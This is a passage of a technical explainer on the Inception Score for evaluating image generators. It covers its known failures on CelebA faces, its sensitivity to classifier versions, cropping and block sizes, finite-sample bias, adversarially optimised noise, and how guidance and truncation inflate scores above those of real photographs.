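|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best GAN without labels, Salimans and colleagues | No | 6.86 |
| 2016 | Best GAN with labels, Salimans and colleagues | Yes | 8.09 |
| 2017 | Progressive GAN, Karras and colleagues | No | 8.80 |
| 2017 | AM-GAN, Zhou and colleagues | Yes | 8.91 |
| 2018 | BigGAN, Brock and colleagues | Yes | 9.22 |
| 2020 | DDPM | No | 9.46 |
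| 2020 | StyleGAN2-ADA | No | 9.83 |
| 2024 | SiDA | No | 10.32 |
| 2025 | D2O | No | 10.11 |
| | Real photographs | | about 11.2 |

D2O comes from *Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025), which also turns a trained diffusion model into a one-step generator. *DiFA* (2026), a method for improving the sampling steps of diffusion models, still reports the Inception Score on CIFAR-10, along with FID and a newer distance based on a different network.

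### How much does closeness to 11.2 show?

The Inception Score of the best generated images rose from 72% of the real-image score in 2016 to 92% in 2024. A rise that large very likely reflects better pictures. FID on CIFAR-10 also improved over part of the same period, falling from 14.73 for BigGAN to about 1.5 for SiDA.

Differences of a tenth or two near the top mean much less. *Adversarial Score identity Distillation* reports two versions of its generator, and the one with the higher Inception Score (10.32 against 10.19) has a slightly worse FID (1.516 against 1.499). The paper also mentions a concern that discriminators built on ImageNet-trained networks may improve FID by passing ImageNet features to the generator. D2O uses such discriminators. The concern could also apply to the Inception Score, since its classifier was trained on ImageNet too.

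The remaining gap between generated and real images also depends on which real-image score one uses. SiDA's 10.32 is 0.9 below a reference of 11.24 and 1.6 below the published value of 11.95, but above the 9.74 that Barratt and Sharma measured with another version of the classifier. A comparison is fair only if the same code scored both the generated and the real images.

A lower score doesn't necessarily mean less realistic pictures. In *Learning to Avoid Errors in GANs by Manipulating Input Spaces*, real CIFAR-10 photographs scored 11.41 at full size and 9.70 after cropping to the central 28 by 28 pixels. The crop removes only two pixels from each edge and the photographs are still real, but the score falls by 1.71, which is more than the gap between SiDA's score and the usual reference of 11.24.

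A score of 11.2 would not show that a generator had matched the dataset. Barratt and Sharma suggest treating the score of held-out real images as a kind of upper bound, but a generator can exceed it by giving up variety, as BigGAN did on ImageNet. If real photographs have about 285 effective labels across the set and 25 per image, a generator with 180 across the set and 16 per image would get almost the same score. Its images would be easier to classify, but the set would have more than a third fewer effective labels.

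## CelebA: a narrow scale on which broken faces can score higher

Real photographs of celebrity faces have an Inception Score between 3 and 4, roughly a third of the score for CIFAR-10. Alexander Jung's *Learning to Avoid Errors in GANs by Manipulating Input Spaces* reports 3.29 for CelebA, and *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) reports 3.76. The latter also reports 2.36 for real LSUN bedroom photographs. No set of images can score below 1, so on these datasets the gap between the lowest possible score and the score of real photographs is less than 3 points.

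### Labelling a face without a label for faces

ImageNet has no category for faces or for people in general, so the closest categories for a portrait are things that appear around the face, such as wigs, sunglasses, bow ties and cowboy hats. The classifier's guesses therefore probably depend more on clothing, hats and backgrounds than on eyes, noses and mouths.

Such a classifier gives most portraits similar labels, so the label distribution p(y|x) for one face is close to the average p(y) for the whole set. A score of 3.29 corresponds to a mean divergence between the two of ln 3.29, or 1.19 nats (about 1.7 bits), compared with 7.9 bits for ImageNet validation photographs, which score 234. A set of real faces has only 3.3 times as many effective labels as a typical single face, which could mean 33 labels against 10, or 99 against 30.

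Accessories could raise the score. Suppose a third of the faces in a set wear cowboy hats, a third wear sunglasses and a third wear bow ties, and the classifier labels each accessory with certainty. The set scores 3.0, nearly as much as real CelebA photographs. Giving every face better teeth or a more symmetrical nose would leave the score at 3.0, while removing the accessories could lower it towards 1.

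*A U-Net Based Discriminator for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) tests U-Net GAN, a version of BigGAN whose discriminator judges every pixel as well as the whole image, on several datasets. U-Net GAN had an Inception Score of 12.29 on COCO-Animals, which contains photographs of ten kinds of animal, and 3.33 on CelebA at the same image size. Yet its faces were much closer to their dataset than its animals were, with an FID of 2.03 against 13.73. FIDs from different datasets are not strictly comparable, but the Inception Scores alone would suggest that the face generator was far worse, and nothing else in the results supports that. According to the paper, a high-quality face can still score low because the classifier does not assign it to a distinct class.

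Inception Scores can differ even between two datasets of faces. U-Net GAN scored 4.46 on FFHQ, higher than on CelebA, although its FID of 7.48 was worse. FFHQ has 70,000 faces and varies more than CelebA in age, ethnicity, accessories and viewpoint. The extra accessories may account for some of the higher score, but the FFHQ images were also larger, at 256 by 256 pixels instead of 128 by 128.

### Jung's broken faces

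Jung wanted to reduce the number of badly deformed faces that a GAN produces. He added small networks, called LIS ("learned input space") modules, that slightly change the list of random numbers before the generator turns it into a face. During training, a module learns to move the list away from those that lead to deformed faces, while a penalty keeps the new list close to the original.

Jung trained models with no modules, one module and three modules on CelebA, at 80 by 80 pixels. He also trained a three-module model without the penalty, and it collapsed. A model with modules can generate images with some or all of its modules switched off, so one model can supply several sets of images. Jung took 50,000 images from each set, enlarged them to 299 by 299 pixels and computed their Inception Scores.

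| Images | How they looked to Jung | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Real faces | | 3.29 |
| Three-module model, all modules off | Low quality, most "severely broken" | 2.58 |
| One-module model, module off | | 2.13 |
| Three-module model, one module on | | 1.86 |
| Model without modules | Large flaws and completely broken faces still common | 1.84 |
| Three-module model, all modules on | Slightly better than one module, plainer backgrounds | 1.83 |
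| Three-module model, two modules on | | 1.77 |
| One-module model, module on | Almost no completely broken faces | 1.62 |
| Three-module model without the penalty | Collapsed | 1.51 |

The severely broken faces scored higher than any other generated set. The model with almost no broken faces scored 1.62, only 0.11 more than the collapsed model. Jung saw "only a minor correlation" between the scores and the visual quality of the images.

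The most useful comparisons are between sets from the same generator. Switching on all three modules of the three-module model repaired most of its faces but lowered the score from 2.58 to 1.83. Switching on the single module of the one-module model lowered the score from 2.13 to 1.62. On CIFAR-10, switching modules on raised the score. A three-module model scored 4.59 with its modules off, and 5.13, 4.88 and 5.02 with one, two and three of them on. Jung preferred the images made with two modules, so his favourite set did not have the highest score there either.

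Jung's explanation is that the score uses the last layer of the classifier, which is the most abstract and should be robust to noise and distortion. That could explain why broken faces score the same as good ones, but not why they score much higher. More likely, the score rises because badly deformed faces no longer resemble the other faces. If the classifier gives one face some probability of being a mask and another some probability of being a dog, the predicted labels vary more across the set, which raises the score.

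The modules also made backgrounds more uniform and left more of the faces looking straight ahead. This loss of variety should lower the score, so part of the drop may be correct. It is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the three-module model had plainer backgrounds than the one-module model and still scored higher, 1.83 against 1.62.

This experiment is too small to support broad conclusions. Jung alone judged the images, and all his models belong to one family. His paper, a preprint, gives a single score for each set with no range of error. The real faces were crops of 160 by 160 pixels, twice the width and height of the generated images, so they had more detail before enlargement and their score of 3.29 may be too high for a fair comparison. These limits don't explain away the gap between 2.58 and 1.62, since those two sets had the same image size and were processed the same way.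 But other researchers would need to run their own experiments to show that the problem extends beyond Jung's models.

### Damaging real faces on purpose

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, started from real CelebA photographs and made them worse in controlled steps. This removes the need for anyone to judge quality by eye, because more damage means a worse set of faces by construction. They used 50,000 photographs and six kinds of damage, each at three levels of severity:

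- random noise blended into the image, making up as much as 75% of it
- blur
- five black rectangles in random places
- a swirl that twists part of the picture into a spiral
- "salt and pepper" noise, which turns up to 30% of the pixels black or white
- replacement of up to 75% of the faces with ImageNet photographs

A good metric should get steadily worse as the damage increases. FID did so for all six kinds of damage, but according to Heusel and colleagues, the Inception Score "fluctuates, stays flat or even, in the worst case, decreases".

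That description needs care, because the Inception Score should fall as images are damaged. Heusel and colleagues had turned the score into a distance by subtracting it from its maximum, so that both metrics should rise with damage. If this distance decreased, as the complaint implies, then the Inception Score rose as the faces got worse, which is the same failure that Jung found.

Replacing faces with ImageNet photographs is the easiest case to work out. Suppose the faces score 3.3 by themselves and the ImageNet photographs score 234. Mixing two groups cannot lower the average divergence below the weighted average of the two, because each group's images are at least as far, on average, from the mixed p(y) as from their own. With a quarter of the faces replaced, the score is therefore at least

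3.3^0.75 × 234^0.25 ≈ 9.6.

When three quarters of the faces are replaced, the Inception Score is at least 80. A face generator that produced a zebra or a teapot in every fourth image would score nearly three times as high as real faces.

The other kinds of damage could move the score in either direction. Black rectangles in random places change each picture differently, which may spread the labels out and raise the score. Heavy noise makes all the pictures look alike, which should bring every label distribution closer to the average and lower the score. Real faces have a mean divergence of only about 1.2, so a small change in either direction can alter the ranking.

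The tests used artificial noise and black rectangles, which are not the mistakes that GANs typically make. Heusel and colleagues also introduced FID in the same paper, so they had a reason to choose tests that it would pass. They reported the results as curves, without exact values. Still, the tests support Jung's finding with a different method that doesn't rely on anyone's judgment of how faces look.

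### Dividing by the real-image score

If real faces score 3.3 and real CIFAR-10 images score 11.2, an obvious remedy is to report every score relative to the real images from the same dataset. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks*, did this for CelebA and LSUN bedrooms. They defined a relative score,

RIS = 1 − IS / IS₀,

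where IS₀ is the score of real training images. Lower is better, and zero means that the generated images score the same as real ones. They also replaced the Inception classifier with ResNet-34, another network trained on ImageNet, and found that the choice between such networks made little difference.

Division puts real images at the same point for every dataset, so a reader no longer has to remember that 3 is a high score for faces and a very poor one for CIFAR-10. But dividing every score on a dataset by the same number cannot change the order of the models. With Jung's figures, the formula gives 0.22 for the severely broken faces and 0.51 for the model with almost no broken faces, so the broken faces still come out closer to real ones.

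The other end of the scale still differs by dataset, too. The lowest possible Inception Score is 1, so the worst possible relative score is 1 − 1/IS₀. The table uses real-image scores from the standard Inception classifier because Xu and colleagues do not report theirs.

| Dataset | Real-image score | Worst possible relative score |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 256 by 256 pixels | 234 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.24 | 0.91 |
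| CelebA | 3.29 | 0.70 |
| LSUN bedrooms | 2.36 | 0.58 |

A relative score of 0.5 is therefore close to the worst possible result on bedrooms, but about halfway down the scale on ImageNet.

Xu and colleagues then tested whether the relative score rises, as it should, when generated images replace real ones. They began with 2,000 real images and gradually replaced them with images from DCGAN. The score rose on CelebA but fell on LSUN bedrooms, meaning that the generated bedrooms scored better than real ones. They ran the tests five times with different random samples, so the fall was probably not due to chance.

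They also used real images to imitate two ways a generator can lose variety. They sorted the training images into 50 clusters of similar pictures. When they replaced all the images in a cluster with its central one, the relative score got worse, as it should. When they removed whole clusters and filled the gaps with images from the remaining ones, the relative score barely changed, even when almost all the clusters were gone. A face generator could therefore lose most kinds of face and keep nearly the same score.

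Small shifts and rotations had almost no effect on the score, which is desirable because moving a face by four pixels doesn't make it worse. Xu and colleagues also tested a modified Mode Score, which uses the same label probabilities and failed in the same ways. Their other metrics, including FID, used internal features of ResNet-34 and mostly passed the tests that the relative score failed. Xu and colleagues conclude that these features are more general than the final label probabilities, which are tied to ImageNet's categories.

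*An Improved Evaluation Framework for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) found that an ImageNet-trained Inception network fails to capture the fine details of CelebA faces, and that FID computed from its features disagreed with human judgement.

The generated bedrooms scored higher than real ones, as BigGAN's images did on ImageNet, although *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* and Xu and colleagues treat the real-image score as an upper bound. *Demystifying MMD GANs* compared its models' Inception Scores with the real bedrooms' score of 2.36 and concluded that the measure is "not meaningful for this dataset". Some of its models made bedrooms that were hard to tell from real ones by eye, so the problem was not simply that all the generators were poor.

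### Small gaps between good models

Most of the evidence against the Inception Score on faces comes from broken, damaged or missing images. The score has a better record when comparing two models that both work well. U-Net GAN had a higher Inception Score and a lower FID than BigGAN on CelebA, FFHQ and COCO-Animals, with both software versions used in the 2020 paper.

| CelebA, 128 by 128 pixels | Inception Score, TensorFlow | Inception Score, PyTorch | FID, TensorFlow | FID, PyTorch |
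|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 3.23 | 3.08 | 4.54 | 3.70 |
| U-Net GAN | 3.43 | 3.33 | 2.95 | 2.03 |

The software libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch use slightly different copies of the Inception network. Switching libraries changes BigGAN's Inception Score by 0.15, while switching from BigGAN to U-Net GAN raises the score by 0.20 or 0.25, depending on the library. If one paper reported BigGAN's score from TensorFlow and another reported U-Net GAN's from PyTorch, the difference between the models would shrink to 0.10. FID also depends on the library, but U-Net GAN improved it by 35% in one library and 45% in the other, so the difference between the models is easier to see.

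The two published scores for real CelebA faces, 3.29 and 3.76, differ by more than the scores of BigGAN and U-Net GAN do. U-Net GAN's score, measured with TensorFlow, is above the first figure and 9% below the second. The 2020 paper's tables don't include a score for real faces, which would settle whether U-Net GAN scores higher than they do. The Inception Score can still help researchers compare two face generators, but, as on CIFAR-10, only if they use the same code and cropping throughout.

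### Classifiers trained on faces

Barratt and Sharma recommend training the classifier on the generator's own dataset. This is hard to do for CelebA because it has no object classes, so someone has to decide what the classifier should distinguish.

One answer is to use people's identities as the classes. Zheng and Sun (2018), in *Disentangling Latent Space for VAE by Label Relevant/Irrelevant Dimensions*, used FaceScrub, a dataset with 92,000 training photographs of 530 people. They trained a classifier on real data, generated 100 faces of each person with each model, and computed the Inception Score from the classifier's labels.

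| Model | How the faces looked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| cVAE | Highly blurred | 9.55 |
| cGAN | Collapsed | 10.02 |
| cVAE-GAN | Similar in quality to Zheng and Sun's | 16.75 |
| Zheng and Sun's model | Similar in quality to cVAE-GAN's | 17.91 |

This ranking makes much more sense than the one in Jung's experiment. The blurred and collapsed sets are at the bottom, and the two models whose faces looked equally good are close together at the top. Measuring identity is also reasonable here, because each model had to depict a particular person.

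The numbers are still hard to interpret by themselves. If the classifier recognised all 530 people with certainty and each appeared equally often, the score would be 530. The reported 17.91 is far below that limit, but the score for real photographs may be too, and Zheng and Sun do not give one. An identity classifier would also be less suitable for scoring a generator of new faces. A flawless portrait of someone who does not exist matches none of the 530 people, so the classifier might spread its probability over many names, as it would for a blurred picture.

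Attributes can also define the classes. *Uncertainty in Neural Processes* (2020) made a class from each combination of four yes-or-no CelebA attributes (male, black hair, smiling and young), which gives 2⁴ = 16 classes and a maximum score of 16. One class is young, smiling women without black hair.

A classifier trained this way at least uses features of the face and hair, instead of matching the image to the nearest ImageNet object. But it has no label for broken faces, so it may assign a face with a misplaced eye to a class with full confidence if the face also has black hair and a clear smile. As with a CIFAR-10 classifier, a generator could also get the maximum score by repeating one clear image of each class.

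Each classifier also has its own scale. A score of 10 is impossible with eight classes and respectable with sixteen, but in Zheng and Sun's experiment it was a sign of a collapsed model. With the ImageNet classifier, a score of 10 on CelebA would be about three times the score of real faces and a strong sign that something had gone wrong. Inception Scores from different face classifiers therefore cannot be compared, even when the models generate the same kind of image.

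Rosca and colleagues left the Inception Score out of their CelebA experiments. They measured diversity by comparing pairs of generated faces using a standard measure of image similarity that needs no labels. When they added noise to real faces, the noisy set scored as more diverse than the original. They therefore ranked models by how close their diversity was to that of real faces, so exceeding it did not improve a model's rank.

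## What moves the score when the images get no better

The same 50,000 photographs can have an Inception Score of 9.7 or 11.2, depending on which copy of the classifier a researcher downloads. The score also depends on how a program enlarges and crops the images, how many it scores at a time, and sometimes the order in which it reads them.

### Three classifiers, one set of photographs

Barratt and Sharma scored the CIFAR-10 training photographs and the ImageNet validation photographs with three versions of the Inception network that label ImageNet photographs about equally well.

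| Version of the classifier | First choice correct on ImageNet | CIFAR-10 score | ImageNet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V2, TensorFlow | 75.6% | 11.24 | 63.0 |
| Inception V3, PyTorch | 77.2% | 9.74 | 63.7 |
| Inception V3, Keras | 77.7% | 10.85 | 65.9 |

The highest and lowest CIFAR-10 scores differ by 1.5, about as much as the score rose from 2017, when Karras and colleagues reached 8.80, to 2024, when SiDA reached 10.32.

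No fixed factor converts scores from one version of the Inception network to another. Switching from the PyTorch version to the TensorFlow one raises the CIFAR-10 score by 15% but lowers the ImageNet score by 1%.

Networks with nearly equal accuracy can differ this much because accuracy depends only on the first choice, while the Inception Score depends on all 1,000 probabilities. A network that gives "airliner" a probability of 0.9 and one that gives it 0.5 can both classify the airplane correctly, but the second one's label distribution has much higher entropy. Barratt and Sharma attribute the differences to the randomness of training, which leaves each network with slightly different weights. Their comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the TensorFlow network also has a different design from the other two, and software libraries can differ in how they enlarge images.

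Enlargement matters a great deal for CIFAR-10 because the classifier's input has about 87 pixels for every pixel in the original image, and the program has to calculate the extra ones from their neighbours. According to the documentation of torch-fidelity, a later program for computing such metrics, the original TensorFlow code's method of enlargement and its copy of the network effectively became part of the metric. A researcher who correctly implements the published formula in another library can therefore get a score that isn't comparable with those in the literature. The documentation of MMEditing, a toolkit for image generation and editing, recommends downloading a specific copy of the network and warns that using PyTorch's own copy may change the results significantly.

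Cropping can have an even larger effect. In *Learning to Avoid Errors in GANs by Manipulating Input Spaces*, it lowered the score of real CIFAR-10 photographs from 11.41 to 9.70. The crop removes 23% of the pixels, and the remaining ones must be enlarged more. The generator in that experiment learned from the cropped photographs, so its score should be compared with 9.70. Its best score, 5.13, is 53% of 9.70 but only 45% of the 11.41 for uncropped photographs.

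### Dividing the images into blocks

A set of 50,000 images is usually split into ten blocks of 5,000. Barratt and Sharma varied the number of blocks but kept the PyTorch network and the total number of images the same.

| Blocks | Images per block | Mean score | Standard deviation between blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 9.91 | |
| 5 | 10,000 | 9.89 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 9.87 | 0.19 |
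| 50 | 1,000 | 9.67 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 500 | 9.45 | 0.38 |
| 200 | 250 | 9.09 | 0.50 |

The score falls with smaller blocks because each block has its own average label distribution p(y). By chance, a small block contains too many images of some kinds and too few of others, which shifts its p(y) toward the images it contains. Those images are then closer to p(y) than they would be to the average for the whole set, so their divergences are smaller. With one image per block, every block scores 1.

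Researchers usually report the standard deviation between blocks after a ± sign. Readers can easily mistake it for the uncertainty of the mean, but it measures how much the score varies from block to block. The mean of ten independent blocks varies only about a third as much.

Splitting the images into the usual ten blocks lowers the score by only 0.05 here, less than the other inconsistencies in the paper. Barratt and Sharma do not name the images in this experiment, but judging by the scores, they are probably from CIFAR-10. In their comparison of networks, CIFAR-10 scores 9.74 with the PyTorch network and ten blocks, compared with 9.87 here. Some unreported setting probably differed between the two.

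The number of blocks matters more when there are fewer images to divide. *Object-Centric Image Generation from Layouts* (2020) compares methods that generate a picture from a plan of where each object should go. Earlier papers had divided their images into three to five blocks, and the researchers had to ask some of the earlier teams which number they had used. Using fewer blocks raised the score of every relevant method. The researchers used five for all of them, and cautioned that the evaluation sets in this field are far smaller than the recommended size. Some earlier papers had also replaced the Inception classifier with the VGG network.

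Barratt and Sharma propose computing p(y) once from all the images and omitting the exponential. The mean divergence then doesn't depend on how a program splits the images, but it still depends on the total number of images.

### Why a finite sample scores too low

A score from any finite number of images is too low on average. Chong and Forsyth prove this in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* and show that the size of the error depends on the generator.

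The proof starts from the logarithm of the score, H(y) − H(y|x). The second term is an ordinary average over images, so it varies from sample to sample but is correct on average. The first term is too low on average because p(y) is estimated from the sample and entropy is concave. An error in p(y) in one direction lowers the entropy by more than an equal error in the other direction raises it.

For a classifier with two labels, let P be the true average probability of one label and N the number of images. Let C be the variance of that label's probability from image to image. The average estimate of the first term is then approximately

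H(y) − C / [2N × P(1 − P)].

The error halves when the number of images, N, doubles. It also grows with C, which depends on the generator's images, so two generators scored on the same number of images can have different errors.

In the earlier four-label example, one generator made only cats and ships, which the classifier labelled with full confidence. The other made all four kinds of image, and the classifier gave the main label a probability of 0.81. Both have a true score of about 2.0. Extending the formula to four labels gives an error in the logarithm of the score of 0.50/N for the first generator and 0.84/N for the second. With 50 images each, the first would score 1.0% too low on average and the second 1.7% too low, so the generator with more variety would appear slightly worse.

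The formula also gives an upper limit on the error. A label's probability lies between 0 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed P(1 − P), and with K labels the error in the logarithm is at most about (K − 1)/(2N). For 1,000 labels, this means an error in the score of at most about 10% with 5,000 images and 1% with 50,000.

To remove most of the error, Chong and Forsyth extrapolate to an infinite number of images:

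1. They generate 50,000 images.
2. They compute the score for samples of different sizes, starting at 5,000.
3. They plot the scores against 1/N and fit a straight line.
4. They read off the value where 1/N is zero, which corresponds to infinitely many images.

Nobody can generate infinitely many images to check an extrapolated score, so the method was tested by predicting the score for 100,000 images from only 50,000. For BigGAN on ImageNet, the predictions were close to the measured scores. Barratt and Sharma's experiment with blocks also fits a straight line well at first, with the score falling by about 0.005 for each additional block. Extending that line to zero blocks gives about 9.92, almost the same as the 9.91 for a single block of 50,000 images.

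The score also varies by chance. Chong and Forsyth scored BigGAN on ImageNet 50 times, using 5,000 images each time, and got a mean of 92.96 with a standard deviation of 2.14. They reduced the deviation to 1.64 by taking the generator's inputs from a Sobol sequence, a list of numbers that covers the range more evenly than random draws do. This method requires control over the generator's inputs, so it can't be used by someone who has only the finished images.

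Chong and Forsyth advise researchers never to compare generators on scores from a finite sample. This is too strict for CIFAR-10, where the error with 50,000 images in one block is less than 0.01. Their example of two models switching rank as the sample grows uses the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). For the Inception Score, they show that the error depends on the generator, but they don't show it changing a ranking. The advice is more relevant to ImageNet, where a generator that covers all 1,000 labels could lose up to 10% of its score in blocks of 5,000 images, while one that covers only a few dozen labels would lose almost nothing.

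### Do real ImageNet photographs score 64 or 234?

Barratt and Sharma report a score of about 64 for ImageNet validation photographs. The BigGAN paper reports much higher scores for real photographs, 234 at 256 by 256 pixels and 166 at 128 by 128. If 64 were the right reference, even BigGAN's lowest setting, at 124.5, would score nearly twice as high as real photographs.

Neither the network nor the sample size can explain the gap. All three networks gave scores within 5% of one another, and correcting for blocks of 5,000 could raise the score of 64 only to about 71.

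Small images are an unlikely explanation, because Barratt and Sharma's validation photographs were probably close to full size. They measured an average label entropy of 1.97 bits for these photographs, or about 3.9 effective labels per image. *Instance Selection for GANs* reported a score of 59.1 for real ImageNet photographs at 64 by 64 pixels, which implies about 15 effective labels per image if some 900 are in use across the set. The classifier was therefore much less certain about the small photographs than about Barratt and Sharma's.

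The entropy also shows roughly what the score should have been. The validation set has 50 photographs in each of 1,000 categories, so it should have nearly 1,000 effective labels. Dividing that by 3.9 gives a score of at most about 255, which is close to 234. A score of 64 corresponds to only about 250 effective labels, which suggests that each block contained only some of the categories.

That could happen if the program read the photographs in class order. PyTorch's usual loader for such datasets expects one folder per category and reads the folders one after another, so ten consecutive blocks would contain about 100 categories each. The code in *inception score pytorch* (Barratt, 2017) cuts the images into consecutive blocks without shuffling them. It doesn't record how the ImageNet files were arranged, or whether it was used to compute the published scores.

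Class order would certainly lower the score, but whether the score would fall to 64 is less clear. If the classifier gave all its probability to the 100 categories in a block, the block would score about 100/3.9, or 26. For the block to score 64, the classifier would have to give at least 19% of its probability, on average, to categories outside the block.

About half of that could come from the way Szegedy and colleagues trained the network. They used label smoothing, which sets a target of about 0.9 for the correct label and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over all the labels. This would put about 9% of the probability outside the block. The other 10% would have to come from mistakes and doubtful cases. The networks' first choice is wrong for 22% to 24% of the photographs, but many of these mistakes confuse similar categories, such as two breeds of dog, which are usually close together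 in the class order. So 10% is possible but seems a little high.

The variation in score between blocks is stronger evidence. Barratt and Sharma report a standard deviation of about 8, or 13% of the score. Scores for random samples of 5,000 of BigGAN's ImageNet images varied by only 2.3%, and scores for the blocks of CIFAR-10 photographs varied by 1% to 2%. A deviation of 13% makes sense if one block contains mostly dogs and another mostly tools and vehicles.

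Class order is therefore the most likely explanation. Scoring the photographs once in class order and once shuffled would settle the question. The same mistake can affect generated images if a researcher saves them one category at a time. Some later programs try to prevent this by shuffling the images. According to torch-fidelity's *Miscellaneous* page, the program sorts the files by name and then shuffles them, unless the user turns shuffling off. TorchMetrics' *Inception Score* documentation also describes random splits.

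### Adjusted noise with a score of 986

Salimans and colleagues warned that optimising the score directly would produce adversarial examples. Barratt and Sharma did this on purpose and got scores close to the maximum of 1,000.

In "A Note on the Inception Score", Barratt and Sharma started with an image of random pixels and chose one of the classifier's 1,000 labels. They calculated how a small change in each pixel value would affect the probability of that label, then moved every value by 0.001 in the direction that raised that probability. After 100 such steps, they repeated the process with a new image for each remaining label. The resulting images still looked like noise but scored 986.10. When they started from the output of a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, the adjusted images scored 900.15 and looked no more natural than before.

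Going through the labels in turn makes p(y) even, and the adjustments make the classifier nearly certain about each image, so both parts of the formula are close to their best possible values. A score of 986 implies at most 1.01 effective labels per image, compared with about 3.9 for real ImageNet photographs.

Such small changes are enough because there are so many of them. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. Each value may have only a tiny influence on the label, but the calculation gives the right direction for all of them, and the influences add up. No value moves by more than 0.1 over the 100 steps, so a person sees much the same picture as before. The classifier was trained only on photographs of objects, so its labels for other kinds of image may not be sensible.

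These scores show that an image can score very high without being recognisable, and that the formula cannot distinguish such images from recognisable ones with the same score. They don't mean that high scores in the literature come from adversarial examples, because no ordinary generator learns this way.

### Choosing the best of many models

Researchers can also optimise the score indirectly, by using it to decide when to stop training, which settings to keep or which network design to use. Barratt and Sharma argue that this favours models whose images are closer to adversarial examples, since those models score higher. They expect the effect to be significant only if researchers optimise the score for a long time.

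Selecting models by their Inception Score exerts much weaker pressure than the experiment with noise. A researcher comparing 50 models has only 50 scores to choose from, while a single step of Barratt and Sharma's method changes every pixel value in its own direction. The researcher is also limited to images that the generators already make, and those generators were trained on real photographs. There is no direct evidence that selection by the Inception Score has pushed published models towards adversarial examples.

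Selecting the best of several scores can also raise the reported result when the images are no better. Chong and Forsyth took a BigGAN trained on CIFAR-10 and scored it 50 times, using 5,000 images each time. The generator never changed, but the scores varied, with a mean of 8.44 and a standard deviation of 0.12. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 50 will be about 0.27 above the mean on average. A researcher who saved 50 equally good versions of a model during training and published the best score would therefore report about 8.7 instead of 8.4. Using 50,000 images per score would reduce this gain to about 0.09.

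Real differences between training runs add to the effect, as in the lucky run that gave Karras and colleagues their score of 8.80. Scoring the chosen model again with new images removes the gain from lucky samples, but not from a lucky training run. To remove that as well, a researcher has to train the model several times and report the average score.

### Copied photographs

A generator that returns its training images can score well without adjusting any pixels. Barratt and Sharma point out that this is the same as starting their optimisation method from real photographs and running it for zero steps.

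On CIFAR-10, a model that perfectly copied the training photographs would get the same score as the photographs themselves, 11.24 with the TensorFlow network. That is higher than the best score for generated images in the table of CIFAR-10 results, although the model would have produced nothing new. It could score higher still by keeping only photographs that the classifier labels confidently and choosing them to cover many labels.

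On ImageNet, copying has a further advantage because the classifier is more confident about the photographs it was trained on. At 128 by 128 pixels, a generator that copied its training set would score 40% higher than new photographs of the same categories.

The Inception Score doesn't reveal when a generator copies its training photographs, and neither does looking at the images, since the copies are real photographs. A researcher has to compare the output with the training set, for example by finding the most similar training photograph for each generated image.

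### Scores above those of real photographs

Generators have also outscored real photographs without copying or adversarial adjustments, by making images that are easier to label.

A photograph of a tree frog half hidden behind a leaf is a valid example of its class, but the classifier may split its probability among several labels. A generator that shows every frog in full view will score higher than the photographs it was trained on.

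BigGAN uses truncation, which redraws any random input too far from zero. GAN researchers usually draw the inputs from a bell curve, so the generator trains mostly on inputs near zero. Chong and Forsyth note that GANs are notorious for producing bad images from the tails of the curve, where they have had little training. Avoiding the tails removes many bad images, but it also removes good images that are unusual.

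Diffusion models can get a similar effect from guidance. In classifier guidance, the program adjusts the unfinished image at each step in the direction that a classifier estimates will make it fit the requested category better. This resembles Barratt and Sharma's method, except that the diffusion model also keeps steering the image towards something realistic. Ho and Salimans, whose own version needs no classifier, were concerned that classifier guidance might increase the Inception Score partly because it works like an adversarial attack.

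The next table compares the scores of BigGAN and Ho and Salimans' diffusion model with those of real photographs, all at 128 by 128 pixels. A set can have at most 1,000 effective labels, so dividing 1,000 by the score gives the largest possible number of effective labels per image.

| Images | Score | Effective labels per image, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Real validation photographs | 166 | 6.0 |
| Real training photographs | 233 | 4.3 |
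| BigGAN, deeper version, lowest score | 124.5 | 8.0 |
| BigGAN, deeper version, strong truncation | 253 | 4.0 |
| Diffusion model, no guidance | 82 | 12.2 |
| Diffusion model, strongest guidance | 421 | 2.4 |

The strongly guided images score two and a half times as high as the validation photographs. They can have at most 2.4 effective labels each, so the classifier is more certain about them than about real photographs, but that certainty has no fixed relation to how realistic the images are.

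The same model can have an Inception Score of 82 or 421 without further training, depending only on how strongly a researcher guides it. Comparing two models by their highest scores may therefore mainly show which researchers were willing to give up more variety in the images.

The score a generator needs to surpass real photographs depends on which photographs it is compared with. At 128 by 128 pixels, validation photographs score 166 and training photographs score 233, so a generator that scores 200 surpasses the validation photographs but not the training photographs.

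## Inspecting images by eye, and how far the score agrees

A generator can get a higher Inception Score than real photographs even when people can tell that its images are generated, so researchers also have people judge the images. In the usual test, a judge sees one image at a time and says whether it is real or generated. Half of the images are real, so guessing gives an error rate of 50%. An error rate closer to 50% means the generated images are more convincing.

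The result of inspecting images by eye depends on who the judges are, how many images they see and for how long, what question they answer, and whether they learn of their mistakes. Informal inspection leaves most of these conditions unspecified. Jung, for example, was the only judge of the faces his own models made.

### The evidence behind the original claim

Salimans and colleagues mixed real CIFAR-10 images with an equal number from their best GAN. Mechanical Turk workers told the real images from the generated ones with 78.7% accuracy. When the researchers kept only the 1% of images with the highest Inception Scores, the workers' accuracy fell to 71.4%.

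The paper does not explain how to rank single images with a measure defined for sets of images. Presumably the researchers used each image's divergence from the average label distribution.

People found the high-ranking images harder to tell from photographs, so the score has some connection with how real an image looks, but the connection is fairly weak. Keeping only the top-ranked 1% of images raised people's error rate from 21.3% to 28.6%, about a quarter of the way to the 50% expected from guessing.

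This experiment also compared images from a single generator, while researchers mostly use the score to compare different generators. To compare generators by eye, the 2016 paper relies on its own researchers' opinion of the images. It gives no Inception Score for the selected 1%, so it doesn't link any particular score to an error rate. The results support some agreement between the score and human judges on CIFAR-10, but they don't show that 8, or any other value, is good enough.

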